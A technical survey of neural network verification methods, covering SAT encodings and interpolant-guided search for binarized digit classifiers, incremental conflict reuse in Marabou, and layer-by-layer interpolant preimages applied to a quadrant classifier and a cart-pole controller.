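In words, at least j of the statements before the i-th are true, or at least j − 1 of them are and the i-th is true too. The last variable, r(n, D), is the neuron's output. For three statements and D = 2, the counter expands to "l1 and l2, or else l3 and at least one of l1 and l2". The counter's size grows with n times D, so a neuron with 100 inputs and a threshold of 50 may need about 5,000 extra variables.

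In the output layer, comparing the scores of two classes also gives a cardinality constraint, because subtracting one class's row of weights from the other's makes each input either cancel or count double. The robustness property takes the same form as for ReLU networks, with changes counted in whole grey levels and every pixel kept within its valid range.

According to Narodytska and colleagues, this was the first exact Boolean encoding of a deep network. Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess independently published another while the paper was under review.

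### Generator and verifier

The guided search splits the formula after the first block of neurons instead of giving a solver the whole formula at once. The generator formula contains the permitted pixel changes and the first block, and the verifier formula contains the remaining blocks and the condition that the label is wrong. The only variables they share are the first block's activations, y, which are few compared with the total number in the formula. The search repeats the following steps.

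1. A solver looks for a solution of the generator. If there is none, the network is robust on this image and the search ends. Otherwise the solution supplies a permitted change to the image and the activations ŷ that it produces.
2. A solver checks the verifier with y set to ŷ. If a solution exists, the change from step 1 fools the network and the search ends.
3. If no solution exists, the solver returns an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the assignments in ŷ that already contradicts the verifier. The search adds the negation of this core to the generator and goes back to step 1.

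The core saves work by excluding many combinations of activations at once. Blocking ŷ alone would exclude only one of the 2^200 possible combinations for 200 neurons, while a core that contains only 20 of the 200 activations excludes every combination that agrees with it on those 20. The search must end because each round removes at least one of finitely many combinations.

A constructed example with three activations shows the whole loop. Suppose the later blocks choose the wrong label exactly when at least two of y1, y2 and y3 are true, and the permitted changes can make y1 true alone, y2 true alone, or none of them true. The generator's first solution is y1 alone. The verifier has no solution for it, and a core is "y2 and y3 are false", since at most one activation can then be true. Blocking this core also removes the case in which all three are false. The generator's next solution is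 y2 alone, with the core "y1 and y3 are false". Blocking that core removes the last of the three combinations after two rounds, so the generator has no solutions left and the network is robust.

### Which formulas are A and B

Narodytska and colleagues describe the blocked formula as an interpolant of the generator and the verifier with y = ŷ, obtained from a core. A cannot be the whole generator, though this wording suggests it is, because the generator would then have to imply the core. In the example it doesn't, because the generator allows y2 to be true, while y2 is false in the first core. If the generator did imply the core, blocking the core would leave no solutions and every search would end after one round.

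The definition does fit if A is just the assignment y = ŷ and B is the verifier. The assignment implies the core because the core is part of it. The core contradicts the verifier by construction, and it contains only activations at the cut. Each core therefore describes a set of activations that the later blocks always label correctly, which underapproximates the full set of safe activations. The paper's definition also requires an interpolant to contain *all* the shared variables. The core "y2 and y3 are false" omits y1, so it qualifies only under the usual definition.

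A successful proof ends with an interpolant for the full generator. Once blocking the cores I1, …, Ik leaves the generator without solutions, every solution of the original generator must satisfy at least one core, so the generator implies "I1 or … or Ik". This formula contradicts the verifier, because each core does, and it mentions only activations at the cut. In the example it simplifies to "y3 is false, and y1 and y2 are not both true". The search thus builds an overapproximation of the reachable activations core by core and completes it in the final round. If the search finds a misclassifying change instead, the cores found so far do not form an interpolant for the two halves.

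Chockler, Ivrii and Matsliah, in *Computing Interpolants without Proofs*, use the same combination for propositional formulas. They enumerate solutions of one formula, since interpolants are easy to find when one side is a single assignment. Their method works with any SAT solver and needs no proof from it. *Model Based Interpolation for Uninterpreted Functions and Integer Linear Arithmetic* (2023) extends the exchange of solutions and cores to integer arithmetic. One practical motive for this work is that proof-based interpolation needs a solver that produces proofs in a format the interpolation procedure can process.

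Proof-based extraction would start from a refutation of generator and verifier together. The refutation repeatedly merges two clauses, one containing a variable p and the other its negation, into a clause without p, until it reaches the empty clause. In McMillan's procedure, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, each clause is given a partial formula. For a clause from A, this is the part of the clause that uses shared variables, and for a clause from B it is "true". Merging two clauses on p joins their partial formulas with "or" if p occurs only in A and with "and" otherwise, much as in the earlier case splits. The formula at the empty clause is the interpolant. Extraction adds little computation to the refutation, but refuting the whole network is the hard computation that the guided search is meant to avoid.

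### Results on three sets of digits

The experiments used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, and two harder variants. One variant rotates each digit by a random angle, and the other puts a patch of a black-and-white picture behind it. Narodytska and colleagues trained one network for each dataset, with internal blocks of 200, 100, 100 and 100 neurons and an output block. The networks correctly classified 95.7%, 71% and 70% of the test images, respectively.

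Two extra layers at the front turn each grey pixel into −1 or 1, which lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point. This makes the problem easier, because changing a pixel by a few grey levels has no effect unless the pixel crosses its threshold. The rest of the network therefore receives the same input for most changes within the permitted range.

From each set, the experimenters picked 200 correctly classified images, 20 per digit, and allowed changes of up to 1, 3 or 5 grey levels per pixel. They first searched among the half of the pixels with the most influence on the output, then among all pixels if that failed. The formulas averaged about 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses. The experimenters compared the solver Glucose on the whole formula, the guided search on the same encoding, and the solver SCIP on an integer linear programming (ILP) version that keeps the thresholds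 as inequalities over integers, all with a limit of 300 seconds per image.

| Images | Largest change | SAT, whole formula | ILP | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 180 (77.3 s) | 130 (31.5 s) | 171 (34.1 s) |
| Plain | 3 | 187 (77.6 s) | 148 (29.0 s) | 181 (35.1 s) |
| Plain | 5 | 191 (79.5 s) | 165 (29.1 s) | 188 (36.3 s) |
| Rotated | 1 | 179 (57.4 s) | 125 (10.9 s) | 197 (13.5 s) |
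| Rotated | 3 | 193 (61.5 s) | 155 (9.3 s) | 198 (13.7 s) |
| Rotated | 5 | 196 (62.7 s) | 170 (11.3 s) | 198 (13.7 s) |
| Background | 1 | 191 (18.3 s) | 143 (40.8 s) | 191 (12.8 s) |
| Background | 3 | 107 (43.8 s) | 67 (52.7 s) | 119 (44.6 s) |
| Background | 5 | 104 (48.8 s) | 70 (53.8 s) | 116 (47.4 s) |

Each entry gives the number of images solved out of 200 and the average time for the solved ones. Over all nine rows, the guided search solved 1,559 of 1,800 cases, slightly more than the 1,528 solved by SAT on the whole formula, though it solved fewer on plain digits. Its advantage was clearer in speed on plain and rotated digits, where its average time was from about a quarter to less than half that of whole-formula SAT. However, these averages cover different images, because each method solved a different set. They also make ILP look better than it was, because they leave out the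 images it failed to solve, and it often finished quickly on the others.

"Solved" includes both proofs of robustness and successful attacks. Narodytska and colleagues separate the two only for the background images, where the guided search proved robustness for 138 of 191 solved cases at size 1, 21 of 119 at size 3, and 4 of 116 at size 5. In the remaining solved cases, it found a change that caused a misclassification, so the cores never formed a complete interpolant. The paper doesn't report how many rounds the searches took or how large the cores were, so it's hard to say how much of the speed came from the cores.

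### Later methods for binarized networks

In *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020), Jia and Rinard removed the sequential counter, which was a weak point, by building cardinality constraints into a SAT solver. Their solver keeps a running count of the true and false inputs to each constraint and infers the output once the count determines it. On a fully connected digit network, it was several orders of magnitude faster than the other solvers they tried. It works on the whole formula and does not cut it between blocks.

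Jia and Rinard also changed the training to make verification easier. Among other changes, they penalised large thresholds. On a network with four convolutional layers trained on MNIST, this penalty reduced the average threshold from 148.3 to 2.7 and the average solving time over 40 images from 2,443 seconds to 0.005. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 98.9% to 96.3%. With their full training method, checking a network of this design against changes of up to 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 took about 0.12 seconds per image. Such changes span about 76 grey levels, compared with at most 5 in the earlier experiments, although Jia and Rinard round the pixels to coarse steps first. No check timed out, and the network was both correct and provably robust on 77.6% of the images.

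Accuracy fell much more on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, where the larger network trained for changes of up to 8/255 classified only 35% of unaltered images correctly.

Integer programming has also improved since its poor results in 2018. In *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, Kim and Luedtke (2025) work forward through the network, collecting facts about the activations that each layer can produce. Some facts fix a single neuron, while others relate neurons to each other, for example by establishing that two are never both on. Separate bounds could not capture this kind of dependence in the two-ReLU example. To check a candidate fact, the method maximises one neuron's weighted sum over the approximation already computed for the previous layer.

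The collected facts hold for all reachable activations at that layer and mention only those activations, so they meet two of the three conditions for an interpolant there. They need not meet the third, which is to contradict the later layers combined with the forbidden output, because the method derives them without using that output. Kim and Luedtke add these facts to the integer program for the whole network. On 445 test problems with a one-hour limit, this raised the number solved from 376 to 431 and cut the typical time from 212 to 26 seconds. The comparison covers only integer programming methods, so it doesn't show whether these methods now outperform SAT.

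*Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Goyal and Dutta, 2026) studies images partly covered by a patch. If the patch has one uniform colour, the network's output changes only at certain colour values and stays constant between them, so robustness can be checked in polynomial time. *Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks* (Singh, Saeedi and Zhang, 2026) rewrites robustness as a minimisation problem for quantum-inspired hardware and shows on binarized MNIST that the approach is feasible. One of its solvers, simulated annealing, is a heuristic that can find a misclassifying change but cannot prove that none exists.

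### Learned conflicts across related queries

The guided search learns from each failed proposal, but only within one check. Many analyses run a long series of similar queries on one network, and most verifiers start each query from scratch. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, reuse what a verifier learned about a ReLU network in earlier queries.

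The method builds on branch and bound. The verifier fixes the phase of one ReLU after another, as active or inactive, and computes bounds after each choice. If the bounds show that no input in the given set can reach the forbidden outputs with these phases, the verifier abandons the branch, and the combination of phases is a conflict.

For example, suppose the inputs of the two-ReLU network from the previous section range from 0 to 1, and the forbidden outputs are those with h1 + h2 ≥ 0.5. If both ReLUs are inactive, the sum is 0, so "both inactive" is a conflict. The conflict still holds if the inputs are restricted to x1 ≤ 0.4, because a smaller set of inputs can't make an impossible combination possible. As soon as the verifier sets the first ReLU to inactive, it can conclude that the second must be active, without computing any bounds.

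Reuse in the other direction would be unsound. With x1 ≤ 0.4, "both active" is also a conflict, since both ReLUs can be active only if x1 ≥ 0.5. But if x1 can be as large as 1, the input (0.8, 0.5) makes both active and gives h1 + h2 = 0.6, which is forbidden. A verifier that kept the conflict would miss this violation. Elsaleh and colleagues therefore allow reuse only when the network is the same and the new input set and forbidden set each lie within the corresponding old set. They prove that every conflict remains valid under these conditions.

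They added the method to the verifier Marabou. A SAT solver stores the conflicts and checks each new branch against them, to either close the branch or deduce further phases. They tried it on three tasks.

- To find the largest robust distance around an image, a verifier tests a series of distances, and each test can reuse conflicts from larger distances. On 1,000 MNIST images the average time fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a speed-up of 1.35. Even so, only 185 images finished in time, compared with 160 without reuse.
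- When a question takes too long, a verifier can split the input set in half, and both halves inherit the conflicts. On 491 questions from training a safety certificate for a spacecraft docking system, the average time fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, a speed-up of 1.92.
- To explain a classification, a verifier can look for a small set of pixels that determines the class whatever the other pixels are. Only 70 of 1,000 traffic-sign images produced reusable conflicts. For these the average explanation shrank from 848.5 to 844.2 pixels, although the search often reached small explanations sooner.

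In the distance task, the verifier recorded about 107 conflicts per image but made only about 8 useful deductions from inherited conflicts, probably in part because the implementation doesn't minimise conflicts. A conflict may include phase choices that didn't contribute to the contradiction, and a longer conflict applies to fewer branches. The guided search on binarized networks gets a core from the solver, so it can drop some of the irrelevant activations.

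A conflict is technically an interpolant between the phases on one branch and the constraints of the question, because the phases imply it and it contradicts the question. A blocked core has the same form but stays valid in different cases. The verifier formula in the binarized search contains the later blocks and the true label, but neither the image nor the permitted pixel changes. A core found for one picture of a 3 would therefore hold for every other picture of a 3, and for larger pixel changes, although Narodytska and colleagues describe no such reuse. A conflict can involve ReLUs from any layer and may depend on the input set, so it carries over only to narrower questions.

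A conflict can also express less than an interpolant in linear arithmetic. It can rule out two ReLUs being active together, but it cannot express a bound such as h1 + h2 ≤ 1, which limits the activations' values in every phase.

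## Working backwards through a ReLU classifier layer by layer

Dathathri and colleagues divide a ReLU network between consecutive layers, whereas the search on binarized networks divides the network only once, after its first block. They work from the output back to the input, computing one interpolant per layer. The last interpolant describes the inputs that lead to a chosen output.

The running example is a classifier that predicts the quadrant of a point in the plane. Both coordinates range from −1 to 1. The network has two hidden layers of ten ReLUs each and a linear output layer with four scores, y1 to y4, and it classifies 99.65% of held-out test points correctly. The goal is to describe the points that the network assigns to the third quadrant, where both coordinates are negative. A perfect network would assign exactly the lower left quarter of the square to that class, so the trained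 network's errors are easy to see.

### One interpolant per layer

The method first runs the network on a set of inputs, which can come from the training data or random sampling. It keeps the samples that miss the target, in this case 150 points that the network places outside the third quadrant, and stores their activations at every layer.

The backward pass starts from the target set of scores, called O4 here, in which y3 is greater than y1, y2 and y4. The method then computes O3, a set of activations of the second hidden layer, followed by O2, a set of activations of the first hidden layer, and finally O1, a set of inputs. In each step, p stands for an unknown list of inputs to that layer.

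| A | B | Interpolant |
|---|---|---|
| The output layer maps p into O4 | p is one of the 150 samples' activations at the second hidden layer | O3, a formula about 10 variables |
| The second hidden layer maps p into O3 | p is one of the 150 samples' activations at the first hidden layer | O2, a formula about 10 variables |
| The first hidden layer maps p into O2 | p is one of the 150 sampled inputs | O1, a formula about x1 and x2 |

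A also contains variables for the layer's outputs, but B does not, so the interpolant can mention only p.

Dathathri and colleagues go layer by layer because the worst-case time to check an interpolant grows exponentially with the number of neurons involved. A single step across the whole quadrant network would involve 20 ReLUs and up to 2^20 (about a million) combinations of phases. Each of the two hidden layers allows at most 1,024 combinations on its own, and the output layer has no ReLUs.

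The quadrant network has 184 weights and constants, too many to follow by hand, so this example applies the same steps to the two-ReLU network from earlier. Its activations are h1 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) and h2 = max(0, x1 − x2), its inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the target is now h1 + h2 ≥ 0.5. Suppose these four samples miss the target.

| Sampled input (x1, x2) | h1 | h2 | h1 + h2 |
|---|---|---|---|
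| (0.2, 0.6) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.2, 0.1) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| (0.3, 0.8) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| (0.6, 0.5) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

At the activations, A is h1 + h2 ≥ 0.5 and B lists the four pairs (h1, h2). The formula h1 + h2 ≥ 0.4 is an interpolant, because A implies it and no sample's sum exceeds 0.2. At the inputs, A therefore requires that the two ReLUs produce h1 + h2 ≥ 0.4, and B lists the four sampled inputs. An interpolant is

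x1 + x2 ≥ 1.2 or x1 − x2 ≥ 0.2.

Checking each phase shows that A implies this formula. If only h1 is active, A requires x1 + x2 ≥ 1.4. If only h2 is active, A requires x1 − x2 ≥ 0.4. If both are active, A requires 2·x1 ≥ 1.4. Since 2·x1 is the sum of x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, x1 + x2 can't be below 1.2 while x1 − x2 is below 0.2. None of the four samples satisfies the formula, but some other inputs that miss the target do, such as (0.5, 0.8), where h1 + h2 is only 0.3.

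### Why the result contains the preimage and none of the samples

If the quadrant network assigns a point x to the third quadrant, then x's scores lie in O4 by definition. The output layer maps x's second-layer activations to these scores, so the activations satisfy A in the first row of the table. A implies the interpolant, so O3 contains these activations. The second hidden layer maps x's first-layer activations into O3, so O2 contains the first-layer activations for the same reason, and one more step shows that O1 contains x. This holds for every such x, so O1 contains the whole preimage.

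Each sampled point's scores lie outside O4, because the method kept only samples that miss the target. The output layer maps the point's second-layer activations to these scores, so the activations violate A. This holds for all 150 samples, so A and B contradict each other, and an interpolant O3 exists that contains none of the samples' activations. Repeating the reasoning with O3 in place of O4, and then with O2, shows that O1 contains none of the sampled inputs.

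The method cannot continue without this exclusion. If O3 contained the second-layer activations of even one sample, that sample's first-layer activations would satisfy both A and B in the next step, so no interpolant would exist.

The exclusion holds only at the sampled points, so its usefulness depends on how densely they fill the domain. In the quadrant example, 150 points cover an area of about 3, so they are roughly 0.14 apart. With eight inputs, each between −1 and 1, the same spacing would take about 1.6 billion points. In higher dimensions, the method has to rely on its bias toward simple formulas, which are more likely to be right between the samples.

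Errors also carry over from one layer to the next. In the two-ReLU network, the input (0.72, 0.5) gives h1 + h2 = 0.44, which is below the target of 0.5. The interpolant at the activations still admits it because it requires a sum of only 0.4. This input then satisfies A, so every interpolant at the inputs must contain it. With the exact condition h1 + h2 ≥ 0.5, the formula "x1 + x2 ≥ 1.25 or x1 − x2 ≥ 0.25" would have been a possible interpolant, and it excludes this input. Including (0.72, 0.5) among the samples would also have prevented the error, because the interpolant at the activations would then have needed a threshold above 0.44.

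A set such as O3 can harmlessly contain lists of activations that no input can produce, because these never bring a wrong input into O1.

### An underapproximation from the complement

To get a set that lies inside the third-quadrant region, the method overapproximates everything else and takes the complement. The target becomes "y1, y2 or y4 is greater than y3", and the samples are 50 points that the network does assign to the third quadrant. The resulting O1 contains every input that the network assigns elsewhere. Its complement therefore contains only inputs for which no score beats y3, and it includes all 50 samples. (The paper prints the indices as 2, 3 and 4, which would compare y3 with itself.)

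If y3 ties with another score for the highest, the input belongs to neither target and may end up in the complement. Writing "at least y3" instead of "greater than y3" keeps such inputs out of the complement.

The two approximations come from separate runs. The network assigns every input in the underapproximation to the third quadrant and every input outside the overapproximation to some other class. Inputs in the overapproximation but not the underapproximation remain undecided.

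### Bounds from a forward pass

Before going backwards, the method goes forwards through the network once to find a lower and an upper bound for every activation. It starts from the input domain and computes the bounds layer by layer, using Ehlers' relaxation and linear programming. Splitting the domain into smaller boxes would tighten them, but Dathathri and colleagues don't do so in this work. During the backward pass, each A then also requires p to lie within the bounds for the inputs of its layer. (The paper's indices are off by one here and pair a layer's inputs with the bounds for its outputs.)

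The bounds from forward reachability describe a box that contains every list of activations the domain can produce. The rest of A describes the lists that the layer sends towards the target. The interpolant has to cover only the overlap, which makes it easier to find. Dathathri and colleagues report that the bounds also make checking it significantly faster. If there is no overlap, the formula "false" is an interpolant, which would prove that no input in the domain reaches the target.

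The method computes the bounds once, without regard to the target, and the backward pass uses these bounds but never tightens them. The bounds also ignore dependencies between neurons, as in the earlier two-ReLU example. *The inverse problem for neural networks* (2023), which computes exact preimages for piecewise-linear networks, also discusses combining forward and backward computation. For approximate preimages, it only conjectures that practical methods exist, comparable to those for approximating the images of input sets.

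The proof above works for any x in the input domain, because the activations of x always lie within the bounds, but it doesn't cover other inputs. It therefore guarantees that O1 contains the part of the preimage inside the domain, but not the rest. The complement used as an underapproximation is likewise reliable only inside the domain. Dathathri and colleagues state their theorem without this restriction, calling O1 an overapproximation of the preimage.

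The two-ReLU network shows how an interpolant can fail outside the input bounds. If (0.6, 0.5) were not among the samples, x1 ≥ 0.4 would be an interpolant at the inputs when both inputs are bounded by 0 and 1. It needs these bounds because h1 can reach 0.4 with a smaller x1 if x2 exceeds 1. For example, at x1 = 0.3 and x2 = 5, h1 is 4.3, far above the target's threshold, but x1 ≥ 0.4 is false.

### Searching for simple interpolants

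Many interpolants exist at each layer, and the choice between them affects all the layers that follow. Dathathri and colleagues avoid interpolants taken from ordinary solver proofs, because these tend to be complicated and may fit the particular samples too closely. They build instead on the method in *Beautiful Interpolants* (Albarghouthi and McMillan, 2013), which searches for simple formulas from the start. The method relies on the heuristic that a simple proof of a special case is more likely to generalise. Dathathri and colleagues expect it to suit neural networks because the concepts networks learn are often simple.

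The algorithm treats A and B as collections of pieces, each a convex polytope, possibly unbounded, defined by a list of linear inequalities. It works on a few pieces at a time. Albarghouthi and McMillan illustrate it with three pieces of A, which descend like a staircase, and two pieces of B.

| Piece | Inequalities |
|---|---|
| A1 | x ≤ 1 and y ≤ 3 |
| A2 | 1 ≤ x ≤ 2 and y ≤ 2 |
| A3 | 2 ≤ x ≤ 3 and y ≤ 1 |
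| B1 | x ≥ 2 and y ≥ 3 |
| B2 | x ≥ 3 and 2 ≤ y ≤ 3 |

Suppose the algorithm starts with A2 and B1. The half-space y ≤ 2.5 separates them, so it becomes the candidate. A solver then checks whether all of A implies the candidate and finds the counterexample (1, 3), which lies in A1. The algorithm adds A1 and finds a single half-space, x + y ≤ 4, that separates both A1 and A2 from B1. This time all of A implies the candidate, and the candidate is inconsistent with all of B, so x + y ≤ 4 is an interpolant for A and B. The algorithm never had to add A3 or B2.

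Farkas' lemma supplies the half-spaces. In the earlier hand calculation, one set of weights turned the inequalities of A into an interpolant. Here each piece gets its own set of weights, and all the pieces of A must lead to the same half-space. Adding x ≤ 1 and y ≤ 3 for A1, or x ≤ 2 and y ≤ 2 for A2, gives x + y ≤ 4. For B1, adding x ≥ 2 and y ≥ 3 gives x + y ≥ 5, which contradicts x + y ≤ 4. The half-space and the weights are unknown, but the conditions on them are linear, so one linear program finds them together or shows that no single half-space works.

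If no single half-space separates a group of pieces, the algorithm splits the group. It generally ends up with several groups on each side and one half-space for each pair of groups. For each group of A, it uses "and" to join the half-spaces that separate the group from the groups of B, which gives a polytope. It then joins these polytopes with "or". Fewer groups make a shorter formula, so the algorithm merges groups when it can. It doesn't look for the smallest possible number of half-spaces, because that problem is NP-complete, so no fast general method is known.

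For the staircase, the solver MathSAT returned an interpolant that simplifies to "x ≤ 2 and y ≤ 2, or x ≤ 1, or y ≤ 1". It is correct but follows the individual steps, and MathSAT's formulas get longer as the number of steps grows. A conventional solver handles one combination of pieces at a time, so it can't find the single slanted line that works for all of them.

Albarghouthi and McMillan tested the algorithm inside a program verifier on 30 small C programs. The verifier proved all 30 correct, while the best of the other tools proved 21. On a formula built so that each half had 1,024 cases, the algorithm took 1.4 seconds and the solver Z3 took 160 seconds. The algorithm was faster because a single equation summarised all the cases. A layer of ten ReLUs has a similar number of cases, so this result is encouraging for networks if a short summary exists.

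When there are few cases, looking for a simpler interpolant takes longer than extracting one from a proof. On a program loop unrolled 12 times, the new method produced an interpolant with 2 symbols, compared with 447 for one taken from Z3's proof, but it took 7.3 seconds rather than about 0.5. With 24 unrollings, it took 138 seconds rather than less than 1, and the interpolants were almost equally long, at 45 and 47 symbols. Scholl, Pigorsch and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Interpolants for Linear Arithmetic*, also seek simple interpolants, but they do so by minimising the number of linear constraints, partly by transforming existing proofs.

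### Changes for ReLU layers

In the backward pass, the pieces of B are single points, and the pieces of A correspond to the phases of a layer's ReLUs. Dathathri and colleagues keep the general loop but change how it checks candidates and forms groups.

Checking that A implies the candidate I takes more computation than any other step of the algorithm. A contains a whole ReLU layer, which general SMT solvers handle poorly. Dathathri and colleagues instead use PLNN-v, Bunel and colleagues' 2018 verifier for piecewise-linear networks. PLNN-v requires the question to be encoded as a network whose output exceeds 0 if and only if a counterexample exists.

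To build such a network, one can give each inequality a margin that is positive when the inequality holds. An "or" then holds if its largest margin is positive, and an "and" holds if its smallest margin is. Max-pooling layers compute the largest value directly and the smallest after a change of sign. Dathathri and colleagues put a sequence of these layers after the layer under study, so that the final output is positive when p satisfies A and violates I. If no p makes it positive, A implies I. Otherwise, PLNN-v returns a point that the candidate I wrongly excludes, and the algorithm adds to I the piece of A that contains this point.

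The SMT solver Z3 does the other check, that I contradicts B. This check is much easier because B is a finite list of points, so evaluating I at each point would be enough.

The new splitting rule does not use Z3's unsatisfiable cores, which the original algorithm used to decide how to break up a group. It starts with one polytope from each side and a hyperplane (a flat boundary) between them. It then checks each remaining polytope, adding it to the group if it already lies on the correct side. Otherwise, the algorithm looks for a new hyperplane that puts this polytope and those already in the group on their correct sides, and if there is none, it splits the polytope off. Processing the polytopes in a different order may give a longer or shorter formula.

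To merge pieces, Albarghouthi and McMillan grouped those whose formulas look alike. All the pieces from a ReLU layer have formulas that look alike, so this doesn't help decide which to group. Dathathri and colleagues instead compare the phases of the ReLUs and put a new piece in the group from which it differs in the fewest neurons. Two pieces that differ in one phase out of ten share nine of the layer's linear formulas, so a common half-space is more likely to fit both.

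Dathathri and colleagues claim that the procedure always terminates with a correct result. The two checks examine every candidate before the algorithm accepts it, so correctness doesn't depend on the new rules. Termination is less clear. Albarghouthi and McMillan point out that their own algorithm could merge and split the same pieces forever, so they require that a group never reappear once split. The algorithm must then eventually either succeed or break every group into single pieces, which a half-space can always separate if A and B contradict each other. Dathathri and colleagues cite this termination theorem for their modified version but don't say whether their merging rule meets the requirement. Enforcing it would be easy, so the gap is probably in the proof rather than the method. Even with the requirement, the termination guarantee puts no useful limit on the running time.

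### Results on the quadrant classifier

The overapproximation of the region that the network classifies as the third quadrant is a union of 5 polytopes, and the underapproximation is a union of 2. The two sets lie close together when plotted, and both show that the network makes mistakes in parts of the third and fourth quadrants. The network provably misclassifies every point of the fourth quadrant inside the underapproximation and every point of the third quadrant outside the overapproximation, except perhaps at ties. The test accuracy of 99.65% indicates how often the network errs but doesn't locate the errors.

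Dathathri and colleagues then checked the local robustness of a larger network, with four hidden layers of 16 ReLUs each, on the same task. They took 50 points from the third quadrant and tested whether the network assigns the same class everywhere within 0.5 of each point along both coordinates. They used Z3 to search each neighbourhood for a point outside the underapproximation U and for one outside the overapproximation O.

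| Neighbour outside U? | Neighbour outside O? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Robust |
| Yes | Yes | Not robust |
| Yes | No | Unknown |

This settled 49 of the 50 points. The queries took 1.4 seconds in total on a quad-core computer, not counting the time to compute U and O. They were fast because they involve only a few half-spaces and no ReLUs.

Dathathri and colleagues conclude from this result that the approximations are quite accurate for this task, and a rough calculation supports them. If the network's boundary is close to the correct one, most points are easy to decide. For example, the point (−0.2, −0.2) has the neighbour (0.3, 0.3), which even a loose overapproximation would exclude. A point stays unknown only if the edge of its neighbourhood falls in the gap between U and O. If points are spread evenly over the quadrant, the share of unknown points is about equal to the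 width of the gap. One unknown point in 50 suggests a width of about 0.02, but with so small a sample, a gap several times wider could have given the same result.

With a distance of 0.5 and a correctly placed boundary, a point can be robust only if both its coordinates are −0.5 or less. Its neighbourhood then reaches or crosses the edge of the domain at −1, where the guarantee for U ends. The "robust" verdicts are proofs if the check considers only neighbours between −1 and 1, but the printed formula omits this restriction. The paper doesn't give the number of robust points among the 49, but it would be about 12 if the points were evenly spread and the network nearly correct.

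### Width, depth and repeated questions

To measure running time, Dathathri and colleagues computed underapproximations of the third-quadrant region for networks with 2, 3 or 4 hidden layers and between 5 and 20 ReLUs per layer. The time rose exponentially with the number of ReLUs per layer and almost linearly with the number of layers. The time axis of their plot reaches 3,000 seconds, for networks with only two inputs and at most 80 ReLUs.

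The running time grows nearly linearly with depth because the method handles each layer separately. Four layers of 20 ReLUs allow 2^80 combinations of phases together, but only about 4 million if each layer is considered separately, and an additional layer adds one more problem of similar size. This works only as long as the sets stay simple, because each A contains the formula from the layer after it. If the number of polytopes grew at every step, the time would rise faster than the depth. The measurements suggest that the number of polytopes didn't grow much on this task.

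Width is the main obstacle, because layers as wide as the blocks of the binarized digit networks are infeasible unless the bounds settle most of the phases in advance. Dathathri and colleagues mention the option of treating sets of neurons separately instead of whole layers. Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks*, compute preimages from linear bounds instead, and one reason they give is that computation otherwise grows exponentially with the number of hidden neurons.

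The time spent computing the sets matters less when there are many queries about the same network. Once the sets exist, a robustness query on the larger quadrant network takes about 0.03 seconds, and the same sets can be reused for any number of points, any distance and any other input condition that linear arithmetic can express. A direct verifier doesn't need the sets but must reason about the ReLUs again for each query, so it is faster overall only when there are few queries. Dathathri and colleagues don't time a direct verifier on the 50 points, so the experiment doesn't show how many queries are needed before computing the sets saves time.

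## Using the extracted constraints on cart-pole and swimmer controllers

Dathathri and colleagues also applied the layer-by-layer method to two networks that control simulated machines. A controller acts on a physical system, so supporting a claim about the system's behaviour requires the equations of motion as well as a description of the network.

### The cart-pole network and its formula for "left"

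In the cart-pole task, a cart on a frictionless track carries a hinged pole, and the controller keeps the pole upright by pushing the cart left or right with a fixed force. The state consists of the cart's position x and velocity ẋ, and the pole's angle θ and angular velocity θ̇. For all four, positive means to the right. According to Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, the documentation of the standard simulation, a run starts with all four values between −0.05 and 0.05. It ends early if the pole tilts by more than 12° (about 0.21 radians) or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre. Each step earns one point, and the version that Dathathri and colleagues used stops after 200 steps, so the highest possible score is 200.

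Their network has two hidden layers, whose widths they don't give. They trained it with deep Q-learning, which uses simulated runs to learn to estimate how much future reward each action will bring. The network outputs one estimate for "left" and one for "right", and the controller takes the action with the larger estimate. The controller scored 200 on average over 100 runs.

For each action, the method took less than five minutes to compute an overapproximation of the states in which the network chooses it. Both results are unions of two half-spaces. Dathathri (2020), in *Scalable Synthesis and Verification*, gives the formula for "left" as

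−0.335·x − 0.06·ẋ + 0.918·θ + 0.202·θ̇ ≤ −0.665, or

−0.110·x + 0.156·ẋ + 0.950·θ + 0.245·θ̇ ≤ −0.015.

Every state in which the network pushes left satisfies at least one of these inequalities, so the network must push right in any state that satisfies neither. In those states, both left-hand sides are greater than their limits. The states form the intersection of two half-spaces, which is a single convex polytope (bounded once the input ranges are added). Because there are only two actions, this polytope is already an underapproximation of "right". The quadrant classifier had four classes and needed a separate run for its underapproximation.

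Putting a few states into the formula shows how to read it.

| State (values not listed are 0) | First left-hand side | Second left-hand side | Formula holds? | Network's push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = −1 | 0.335 | 0.110 | No | Right |
| θ = −0.1 | −0.092 | −0.095 | Yes | Not settled |
| x = −1, θ = −0.1 | 0.243 | 0.015 | No | Right |
| x = 2.2, ẋ = 1.5 | −0.827 | −0.008 | Yes | Not settled |

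Near the centre, the second inequality is much easier to satisfy than the first. With the other three values at zero, a lean of 0.016 radians to the left, less than one degree, is enough to satisfy it. Under the same condition, the first inequality requires x to be at least 1.99, close to the end of the track.

Dathathri and colleagues conclude that the controller pushes right when the cart is left of centre and pushes left when the pole leans left. The formula proves the first statement for states like the one in the top row. It can't prove the second, because it overapproximates the states in which the network pushes left and so may include some in which it pushes right. Proving the second statement would require the formula for "right", which they don't print.

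### What the perfect score shows

Dathathri and colleagues then replaced the network with a controller that pushes left whenever the formula for "left" holds and right otherwise. This controller also scored 200, which they take as evidence that the approximation closely matches the exact preimage.

The two controllers differ only in states where the formula holds but the network pushes right. A perfect score shows that these differences didn't lower the score in the runs tested, but they could still be common, since quite different controllers can reach the maximum of 200. Counting how often the two controllers choose different actions would have been a more direct test. *PREMAP* (2024), a later method that doesn't use interpolants, measures how much of the preimage its approximations cover, including for a cart-pole controller.

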